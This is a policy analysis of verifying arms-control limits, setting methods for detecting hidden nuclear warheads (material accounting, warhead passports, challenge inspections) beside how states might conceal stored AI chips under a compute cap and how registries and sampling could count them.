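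The surest way to find a hidden store is for somebody to reveal it. Suppose 50 people know about the store and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in any year. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. These figures are invented, and a government would choose the people carefully, but it could never be certain that they would all stay silent. A treaty could make disclosure more likely by requiring each state to criminalize taking part in violations and by protecting people who report them. Specialists call relying on such reports *societal verification*.

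A tip is of little use unless inspectors can act on it. Several treaties allow *challenge inspections*, in which one side demands access to a place the other has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets such an inspection go ahead unless enough member states vote to stop it. The nuclear test ban treaty, which has never entered into force, would require approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

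The council argues that the world would see a refusal as an admission of guilt, but this seems too confident, because an honest government might refuse in order to protect other secrets at a military site. Still, refusing after a specific and credible accusation would harm the government, and the accuser would know where to keep looking.

Challenge inspections don't work if inspectors choose sites at random. If a country had 100,000 buildings large enough to hide warheads and used one of them, ten inspections a year would have an annual chance of one in 10,000 of finding it.

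### Adding up the plutonium

Inspectors could check for hidden warheads without searching for them, by working out how much plutonium and enriched uranium a country has ever made. They would subtract what it used in tests, lost in waste or gave up, and compare the remainder with what it has declared. A large shortfall in the declaration would suggest hidden warheads, or at least the material for them.

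Inspectors would begin with factory records. At an enrichment plant, for example, the uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out. The council describes a plant that takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium containing 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium containing the other 3.5. If the plant's records show less enriched uranium than its waste implies, the difference needs an explanation. Inspectors could also check the paper for recent alterations and compare the dates with old satellite photographs.

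The reactors also hold evidence. Most early plutonium reactors used graphite blocks, which contain traces of titanium. As a reactor ran, neutrons turned some of the titanium atoms into heavier ones. The proportions of heavier and lighter titanium atoms in the graphite show how many neutrons passed through it over the reactor's life, and therefore roughly how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Researchers call this method *nuclear archaeology*, and its error may be as low as 2 percent. It would suit Russia well, because thirteen graphite reactors made essentially all of Russia's plutonium. It works less well for the United States, which made about a third of its plutonium in heavy-water reactors.

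South Africa shows what the approach can do under good conditions. It built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them and then invited the IAEA to check. The inspectors could go anywhere and interview former staff. They used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its output day by day, and samples of depleted uranium helped explain a discrepancy in the accounts. They could account for the enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, about 5 percent of the total. But the IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a first bomb, so even with full cooperation and a tiny programme, inspectors couldn't rule out one weapon by calculation alone.

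The same percentage of a superpower's stock amounts to a lot of warheads. US government records show 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than the government can find in its stores or otherwise account for. Most of this gap almost certainly comes from poor measurement and record-keeping, but 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 700 warheads at 4 kilograms each.

For Russia, the council assumed that inspectors could not get the error below 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium. Applied to 2004 estimates of the Russian stocks, those errors come to about 3.2 tonnes of plutonium and 42.5 tonnes of uranium. The plutonium would be enough for 800 warheads at 4 kilograms each, and the uranium for about 3,500 at 12 kilograms each. Many warheads contain both materials, so the two numbers cannot simply be added together.

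A cheating host couldn't safely hide all of that, because the estimate might be accurate. The council defines these errors as two standard errors, so the true stock has a 95 percent chance of being within that distance of the estimate. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the declared stock falls below that range, the host's chance of escaping detection depends on how much it has hidden, as this calculation for Russian plutonium shows.

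| Plutonium hidden | Enough for | Chance that the accounts do not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 tonnes | 160 warheads | 94% |
| 1.6 tonnes | 400 warheads | 84% |
| 3.2 tonnes | 800 warheads | 50% |
| 4.8 tonnes | 1,200 warheads | 16% |
| 6.4 tonnes | 1,600 warheads | 2% |

A host that wanted to be confident of avoiding detection would therefore hide plutonium equal to about a fifth of the accounting error, enough for 160 warheads. Uranium equal to a fifth of the uranium error would make roughly 700 more warheads if each used only uranium.

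A further problem arises if most of the material is still inside declared warheads. Suppose a state has made 500 kilograms of plutonium and says that all of it is in 100 warheads. If each warhead contains 4 kilograms instead of 5, the state has enough left over for 25 more. To rule this out, inspectors would need to know how much plutonium each type of warhead contains, which is one of the secrets that information barriers protect. The uncertainty would shrink as the state dismantled warheads and handed over their plutonium.

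### The warhead passport

The methods described so far require a lot of work from inspectors. Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies have designed a tracking system that would need far fewer visits. Pomper, Alberque and colleagues (2022) first proposed it for nonstrategic warheads in *Everything Counts*, and Pomper and colleagues (2024) developed it into a full verification plan.

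Each warhead would have a *passport*, a file of everything that has happened to it since it left the factory. In a hypothetical example, a Russian warhead leaves its assembly plant in November 2001 and reaches a railway transfer point two days later. In January 2023 it is at a central storage site, where staff check it in an audit and mark it for dismantlement. Each entry gives the time, place, status, main components and escort team. Both militaries already keep this information in their own databases, so nobody would have to attach anything to the warhead.

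The host would not show the passports to the other side. When the system started, it would hand over one hash for each warhead's whole history. After that, it would hand over a new hash for each event. The other side could then issue a *data challenge*:

1. American satellites see a convoy leave a Russian depot on a certain date.
2. Some time later, the United States asks Russia to open the passport entries for that depot and date.
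3. Russia reveals the entries, with the extra data needed to recalculate their hashes.
4. American analysts check the hashes against the ones they received at the time.
5. They compare the entries with what the satellites saw.

If a convoy has no matching entry, Russia has to explain it. The delay is deliberate, because revealing the warheads' current locations could help someone attack or steal them.

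Between challenges, a mathematical check would cover the entries that stay secret. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a later paper by two of the system's designers, Neil Perry and Daniil Zhukov, describes the method. It uses a *zk-SNARK*, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. Suppose the treaty says that a warhead may travel only between declared sites. Each time a warhead moves, the host's computer compares the old and new entries with that rule and produces a proof that the move was legal. The other side's computer checks the proof against the hashes, without learning which warhead moved or where it went.

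Each hash also builds on the one before, so the host can't rewrite an old entry. Each government may distrust the other's cryptography, so the system combines American and Russian hash functions and is secure as long as either one is. Perry reports that the system could handle several updates a day, and the code is public.

The Middlebury team demonstrated the system to senior arms control experts in December 2022 and showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. A software demonstration can show officials what they would and wouldn't be giving away, but it doesn't test the hard part, which is whether the database describes every warhead in the country.

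### The closed system

The proofs show that the host's account is consistent and follows the rules, but they can't show that it includes every warhead. To connect the data to the real world, Pomper and colleagues rely on how militaries handle warheads. In both countries, warheads normally move only between a limited set of depots, railway transfer points and bases, along planned routes and under guard. Each country keeps track of the special trucks, railcars, cranes and forklifts that carry them.

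Under the plan, both sides would declare this *closed system* and put sensors on the equipment, doors and gates. A forklift's sensor might record that it lifted something heavy at a certain bunker and time. If no passport contains a matching entry, the forklift may have moved an undeclared warhead. The idea has a precedent in START I, which normally treated a mobile missile found outside its permitted areas as a violation.

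Warheads would enter the system when the military received them from the factory, and leave it when the storage service handed them to a missile or aircraft crew or sent them for dismantling. Russia says that all its nonstrategic warheads are in central storage, so none should leave the system until it is sent for dismantling. The plan therefore suits these weapons better than almost any measure in earlier treaties.

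How well it deals with warheads outside the system depends on how hard they are to keep there. Pomper and colleagues think doing so for more than a short time would be very hard, because even one warhead would need certified lifting gear, guards and, after a couple of weeks, a controlled climate. A larger secret stockpile would need a second closed system, which satellites and other intelligence would probably find. The National Research Council, however, thinks an ordinary warehouse and a few vans would be enough.

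The Middlebury argument describes how careful militaries treat their warheads, and several of its authors know Russian practice well. But a state cheating on a treaty might also relax its own safety rules. The council's warehouse is plausible for a short period but looks much less plausible over decades, because somebody would have to bring fresh tritium from a declared supply, and the government would have to accept the risk that a few guards, or a thief, might end up in control of a nuclear arsenal.

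### Two ways to cheat

Pomper and colleagues consider two ways a state could cheat. It could secretly make new warheads or refurbish old ones without declaring them, or it could run undeclared warheads through the closed system alongside the declared ones. They conclude that the full set of measures would detect both, and they relate the chance of detecting a single attempt to how many attempts it would take before detection became likely.

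The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 checks, with attempts in place of checks. The detection rates in this table are illustrative.

| Chance of detecting one undeclared move | Moves before detection is more likely than not | Moves before detection is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |

Suppose a state kept 100 undeclared warheads in its normal depots and moved each one twice every ten years for maintenance, making 20 moves a year in total. If sensors and satellites had only a 5 percent chance of detecting each move, the state would probably be caught within the first year and almost certainly within three. This assumes that the moves are independent, but a method that evaded a sensor once would probably evade it again. Even so, repeated moves make warheads harder to hide inside a monitored system.

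According to the council, the most straightforward way to cheat is to move old warheads to a secret building before the treaty starts and then mostly leave them alone. A state that did this would make few undeclared moves for anyone to detect. It would have to falsify some old factory records, but it would not need an elaborate false database, because a notebook would be enough to keep track of 300 warheads.

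### What the diplomats chose in Vienna

A recent simulated negotiation on verifying warheads gives some idea of what governments might accept. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held it during a three-day workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and officials from every UN regional group, including states with and without nuclear weapons. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), published in April, presents the results.

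The participants combined a baseline declaration, on-site inspections, electronic tracking, and extra inspections whenever the data conflicted. They preferred to start with a general framework and add detail later, because they thought a narrow agreement was better than an ambitious one that nobody would sign.

They discussed the passport at length, including whether it would duplicate the baseline declaration or add to it, whether states without nuclear weapons should see its contents or only hashed data, and how to protect the system from hackers. They also debated whether the declaration had to cover all warheads or only those under the treaty's limits. This choice matters most for completeness, because exempting some warheads gives the host an innocent explanation for almost anything an inspector finds.

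The result is encouraging, but it is not an independent endorsement of the passport. The Middlebury center helped found the Vienna center, and Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, helped write both the 2022 proposal and the Vienna report. The participants were also not being asked to give up their own countries' secrets.

A more basic limitation of the extra inspections is that they depend on a discrepancy, and a warhead that has never been in any database may not produce one. Mayhew and colleagues acknowledge that tracking systems do not directly verify that even the declared warheads are present. The deterrent is the enormous effort needed to make false data agree with everything the other side already knows. That deterrent is weaker for Russia's nonstrategic warheads, because the United States doesn't know very much about them. American estimates of their number have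 a range of 1,000.

### How many could stay hidden

The National Research Council judged in 2005 that Russia could probably conceal the equivalent of several hundred warheads, even with detailed declarations and inspections. China might conceal one or two dozen, and India, Israel or Pakistan one or two at most. The differences come mainly from the size and age of the programmes. The council thought confidence would improve as monitoring continued, but that a significant hidden stock could remain possible for decades.

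Whether several hundred hidden warheads is too many depends on the ceiling. Mayhew and colleagues observe that hiding 10 percent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10 percent of 100. The difference is even greater if the number of hidden warheads stays the same while the ceiling falls. This table uses 400 as a reasonable reading of "several hundred".

| Ceiling on all warheads, per side | 400 hidden warheads as a share of the ceiling |
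|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 400 | 100% |
| 100 | 400% |

At a ceiling of 4,000 warheads, which is close to what each country has today excluding retired ones, 400 hidden warheads would be a serious breach of the treaty but would not give Russia much of a military advantage. The United States would still have thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines that Russia could not find. In its examples, the council uses a 20 percent excess as the violation that inspectors should be able to catch, and 400 hidden warheads would reach that level at a ceiling of about 2,000. Few governments would be comfortable with the uncertainty at a ceiling below 1,000, and at a few hundred, the hidden warheads could double Russia's arsenal.

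So a treaty with a ceiling of 3,000 or 4,000 warheads could tolerate the present uncertainty about whether every warhead has been declared, provided it also had inspections and a right to challenge suspect sites. This makes the case for limiting stored warheads stronger than critics of verification usually admit. A treaty with a ceiling of a few hundred would first need decades of consistent records to reduce that uncertainty, and better detectors would not remove the need. That is a good reason to start exchanging hashes while the arsenals are still large.

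## How well AI chips can be hidden when they are switched off

A *compute cap* is an agreed ceiling on the AI computing power that a state or company may own or run. It could fail in the same way as a limit on warheads, because an owner might not declare all of its stock. A state could evade the cap by keeping *stored chips*, which are finished AI chips that nobody has installed or powered. No government has agreed to such a cap, so nobody has yet had to hide chips from one. But outsiders already try to count the chips in large data centres, companies keep big stocks of idle chips, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands more across borders. Each of these gives some idea of how many chips a cheat could hide.

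### A data centre from above

The largest AI data centre operating in November 2026 was a joint project of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Practically all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite photographs:

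- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in long boxes, lined up in a row beside the building.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is typically a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China it is often under a roof, but the cables still come out.

Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons a minute removes 4.396 kilowatts of heat, so that flow would remove about 212 megawatts (144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kilowatts), which is within 1 percent of Epoch AI's figure.

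Most estimates are rougher. The analysts expect about 80 percent of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

They also miss many sites. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to spot because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Few of these owners are trying to hide from satellites, and a government that was trying would presumably hide its sites better.

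Stored AI chips need no cooling towers, generators or substation. They draw no power, give off no heat and, unlike a plutonium warhead, emit no neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises analysts that a very large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. This advice is useful for finding data centres, but it would also lead analysts to rule out the kind of building where a cheat would store chips.

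### A hundred thousand chips in a warehouse

The Nvidia H100 was the leading AI chip of 2023, and analysts still use its AI computing power as a unit, the *H100-equivalent*. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 100,000 of them fill 12,500 servers.

Nvidia's own H100 server is about 36 centimetres high, 48 wide and 90 deep, and weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging. Suppose each packed server sits on a 1.2 by 0.8 metre pallet, and the two together stand 60 centimetres high.

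- **Volume.** Each one takes up 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.58 cubic metres. All 12,500 take up about 7,200 cubic metres.
- **Floor space.** Stacked four high, they make 3,125 stacks, which cover 3,000 square metres. Doubling that to leave room for forklifts gives 6,000 square metres, a little less than a football pitch.
- **Transport.** A long trailer holds 33 stacks, or 132 servers weighing about 22 tonnes. Moving the whole stock would take about 95 truckloads.

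Many ordinary distribution warehouses are several times that size and receive 95 trucks in a few days. Newer chips would need less room. Figures in Epoch AI's report on smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), imply that one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. A cheat could therefore store the same computing power in 5,000 B200 servers, which would take up about half the floor space even though each server is somewhat taller.

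The same chips are much more conspicuous when they are running. In one example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows 1,500 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and network, so 100,000 would draw 150 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses typically add 20 to 40 percent at peak, bringing the total to 180 to 210 megawatts. Elsewhere, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building, which gives 175 megawatts for 100,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each. By either estimate, chips that could be stored in an ordinary-looking warehouse would need a site with about as much cooling as Google's building in Omaha to run.

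### Idle chips already in warehouses

Large stocks of idle chips already exist for purely commercial reasons. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that his problem was a lack of powered buildings, which could leave him with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (quoted in Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs*). GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common type of AI chip.

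Amazon was in the same position a year later. Internal emails seen by Business Insider show that it expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and another $3 billion or so each month after that, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Some of its American data centres lacked the power to run them, so Amazon kept racks in intermediate warehouses. One team complained that it had no clear forecast of when the racks would be installed. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks in a warehouse "best business practice".

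The emails do not give the number of racks waiting. Servers in one of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI examined cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price Amazon's August deliveries alone would come to roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents. If a third of them went into storage, that would nearly match the warehouse example above.

Observers disagree about how many AI chips are idle. Zitron (2026), a persistent critic of the industry, argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that cloud companies are buying chips they will take years to install. He bases this partly on his claim that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity are for AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. A lag of years seems too long for the industry as a whole, given how much AI capacity has visibly come into operation. But even a three-month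 lag would leave three months' worth of sales idle at any time.

Some of the idle stock may have no buyer. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

People disagree widely about the chips of a listed American company, which has no treaty to cheat on, so a secretive government's stock would probably be even harder to estimate from outside. Ordinary commercial storage would also give a cheat good cover. Unlike a warehouse full of undeclared warheads, one full of AI servers has an innocent explanation, at least until a treaty requires owners to declare them. A state that expected a cap could buy more chips than it could use and leave some in storage, undeclared, when declarations were due.

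### Chips that outsiders have lost track of

Smuggling gives a rough measure of how far off a national total of AI chips could be. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's.

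The analysts estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They first added up the publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Then they estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is in the share of smuggling that is detected, which the analysts guess is about 25 percent, though they would not be surprised by anything from 10 to 80 percent.

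Most of the documented total comes from two cases, neither of them proven. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. It is striking that the manufacturer could not find about 50,000 chips when it visited a known customer's sites, though this does not prove that anyone smuggled them.

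Using public records, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips. That makes some 500 chips in total, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and judging by this comparison, public records reveal very little of it.

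For a compute cap, uncertainty about China's total matters more than uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it had obtained legally or made at home. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates gives a total of between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. The high total is nearly twice the low one, about the same ratio as in the American range for Russia's nonstrategic warheads.

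Most smuggled chips are presumably running, though, since the buyers paid well above the normal price and had little reason to leave them in boxes. The smuggling estimates therefore measure how many chips outsiders have lost track of, and are almost no help in working out how many are in storage.

The worldwide figures have a similar gap. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden stock could be larger, because knowing who owns a chip does not show whether it is where the owner says it is.

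### Switching them on

A chip in a crate cannot train or run anything, so a state that wanted to exceed a cap would need somewhere to install its stored chips. This is the strongest reason to think that hidden chips are less dangerous than hidden warheads.

If the state had to build a new site, other countries would probably have plenty of warning. Large AI data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build and bring into operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and satellite images can show the land being cleared at the start. By comparison, the US Navy could add 950 warheads to its submarines in six months.

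Using an existing building would shorten the warning time considerably. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, using gas turbines for power at first. Satellite images could show the turbines and coolers, but governments would have only about four months to notice such a site, agree on what it is and decide what to do.

The quickest way to bring stored chips into use would be to install them in a data centre that already had power and cooling to spare. If Epoch AI's figure for the time between sale and service is a fair guide, the chips could be running within about three months. Server deliveries to a data centre would look normal. By the figures Zitron cites, Microsoft has about 10 gigawatts of capacity that is not built around AI chips, and 100,000 H100s would need only about 2 percent of it. Many older halls could not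 cool that many AI servers close together, so the owner would have to spread them out, but manufacturers have begun to make equipment for such buildings. SambaNova, an American chip company, sells air-cooled AI racks for existing telecoms and shared data centres because new data centres take too long to build (Anthony, 2026, *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*).

A stored chip therefore needs powered floor space before it can be used, roughly as a stored warhead needs an empty launch tube. Such space is currently scarce. Fortune (2025) reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, could stand empty for years because the city's utility cannot supply them with electricity. One of the developers had applied to build in 2019.

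A cap could end that scarcity. If it made owners switch off a large share of their chips, it would leave empty halls with working power and cooling. A cheat could then install stored chips there much faster than anyone could today, so inspectors would have to watch the empty halls as well as the full ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests checking declared data centres for hidden rooms by comparing each building with its design, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear plants.

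### Many small sites

A state could also avoid large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on it. A building with 1,000 needs chillers of the kind found on hotels and hospitals, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

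Electricity records are not much more help. A site with 10,000 chips draws a steady 10 megawatts or more, but so do paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines, and a mine would be a good disguise for a site running AI chips.

How much a small site matters depends on what the treaty forbids. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban anyone from training a model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ and the two loosest at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform up to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that in practice, the time they need is

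time = limit ÷ (number of chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

| H100s at one site | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 5 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hotel | 15 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 100,000 | About as much as Google's Omaha building | 3.5 hours | 5 months |

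A state could break the strictest limit with a thousand chips in a building that nobody would notice, and whether the chips had been in storage would hardly matter. To break the loosest limit, it would need roughly 100,000 chips working together, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting them once they were running.

Dividing 100,000 chips among a hundred small sites would avoid the need for a large building. But training one model across many sites is slower and harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, although researchers are getting better at training models this way over slow connections. The work of running finished models is much easier to divide.

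More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of the hundred had a 2 percent chance of being found in a year, inspectors would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one (the calculation is the same as for undeclared warhead moves). Finding one would prove a violation but would not reveal where the other ninety-nine were.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their analysis covers running chips. Methods that rely on heat, power or cooling can't detect chips in crates, so finding those would depend on human sources and records.

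Chips hidden in a warehouse would still leave a money trail and some people who could report them. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $26 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, the 100,000 chips in the warehouse would have cost about $4 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests that intelligence agencies look for spending of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher wrote with others, also relies on whistleblowers to report hidden stockpiles. It notes that a data centre needs many people, from researchers to air-conditioning technicians. A warehouse needs far fewer, and they may not know what is in the crates. A tip is probably most likely when the chips are bought or when somebody installs them, with a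 long quiet period in between.

### Whether old chips still matter

Companies have a good reason not to hoard chips, because better ones keep appearing. Nadella has said that he does not want to buy too many of any one generation, according to Wccftech's *Microsoft's CEO Reveals That NVIDIA's AI Chips Are "Lying in the Inventory"*. After an H100 had been stored for two years, newer chips would do two and a half times as much work.

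Hidden chips could remain a problem even though the leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a state hid 100,000 H100-equivalents while a rival openly owned a million, the hidden stock would be a tenth the size of the rival's.

| | Rival keeps growing fourfold a year | A cap holds the rival at one million |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
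| After one year | 2.5% | 10% |
| After two years | 0.6% | 10% |
| After three years | 0.2% | 10% |

The percentages show the hidden stock as a share of the rival's. In the first column, the hidden stock hardly matters after two years, but only because the rival's stock grows, and a cap is meant to stop that growth. If the agreement also halted the production of new chips, as some proposals would, the old ones would never become obsolete. Letting owners replace old chips with new ones while keeping the total fixed would make little difference, because the hidden share would still be 10 percent.

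The hidden chips might even become more valuable. Chips in use wear out, and if factories had stopped making them, nobody could replace them, while stored chips would presumably last much longer. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a stock too small to be dangerous when the treaty began might be large enough five years later. Crated chips need only a dry room, whereas stored warheads need fresh tritium every so often, which gives inspectors something to look for.

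## How an agreement could count stored chips

A crated chip is as hard to detect from outside as a buried warhead, so an agreement would have to count stored chips another way. The other two warhead problems are easier to solve for chips. Inspectors can recognise a chip without learning a weapon design, and they have a better chance of knowing whether a state has declared all its chips if tracking starts well before the cap takes effect.

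### Checking a crate

Manufacturers sell AI chips commercially, so an inspector can open a crate, read the serial numbers and compare them with the owner's list without learning much that a customer wouldn't. If she suspects a dummy, she can plug in the server and time it on a problem with a known answer. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would finish 10¹⁷ operations in about two minutes, while an office processor doing a trillion operations a second would take more than a day.

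The inspector would want to run this test on a random sample even if every serial number was right, because an owner could fill a declared warehouse with dummies and install the real chips somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the H100 and some other chips contain a secret digital key. To identify one of these chips, the inspector could send it a random number, have it sign the number with the key, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

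It is harder to decide which chips should count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt work on AI that is much smarter than people at all mental tasks. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concedes that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and avoids the problem by adding up the computing power of a whole group of chips. For now, inspectors could also recognise most AI chips by their large high-speed memory and their special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers.

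Chip owners would still keep some things secret. A running chip may hold an AI model worth billions of dollars, or a military's data, and a data centre's layout shows how its owner connects thousands of chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues point out that a list of the chips a company owns is much less sensitive than a record of what it does with them. New chips in crates hold no models or data, so a warehouse should be easier to open to foreigners than a data centre.

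A warehouse used by a military or an intelligence agency would be an exception, because even the number of chips there might be secret. The draft agreement allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding the problem by keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities.

### Following chips from the factory

A *chip registry* lists every AI chip with its owner and location, and the owner has to update it whenever a chip is sold or moved. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, for three reasons.

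First, a state could train one model across many small data centres, which are hard to find. Scher and Thiergart suggest that even if splitting 100,000 chips among twenty sites raised the cost by 30 percent, the extra cost would not deter a government that had already decided to cheat.

Their second reason is that most data centres have nothing to do with AI, which used less than a fifth of the industry's electricity when they wrote. If inspectors visited every large data centre, most visits would be wasted, and some would be to classified government networks.

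The third reason is that very few factories can make the chips. Scher and Thiergart say fewer than 20 plants make leading AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants as of 2023 for a broader class of advanced chips. It also compares a chip registry to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. Other production steps are even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-speed memory, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

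Under the draft agreement, a new chip would go through these steps:

1. **Manufacture.** Monitors follow the chip through fabrication, testing and packaging, and the fabrication of its memory.
2. **Assembly.** A company builds the chip into a server, and the chip's serial number goes into the register.
3. **Transfer.** The owner's government gives at least 14 days' notice before the chip moves. Inspectors may watch.
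4. **Installation.** The chip goes into a declared site, where monitoring continues.
5. **Destruction.** The chip stays on the books, even if it is broken or surplus, until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

Monitors at a chip factory would have to work inside, comparing the number of silicon wafers that go in with the number of good and faulty chips that come out. Watching the gates, as American monitors did at Votkinsk, would not work, because someone could carry out a few chips in a briefcase.

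### Sampling from the right list

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with American export controls, calls it unfeasible to track every chip through the supply chain because chips pass through so many distributors and resellers in different countries. It proposes that auditors pick chips at random and trace each one through contracts, shipping papers and the records of the site that received it. Baker and colleagues propose similar sampling for a treaty, covering each chip's life from manufacture to destruction.

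Sampling chips has an important advantage over sampling warheads from the host's own declaration. A chip inspector can pick serial numbers from the factory's list, which includes any chips the owner has hidden, and ask where each chip is now.

If factory lists included all 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and honest owners could always produce their chips, inspectors would need the following number of checks.

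| Hidden chips | Share of all chips | Checks for a 95% chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | About 60 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | About 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | About 6,000 |

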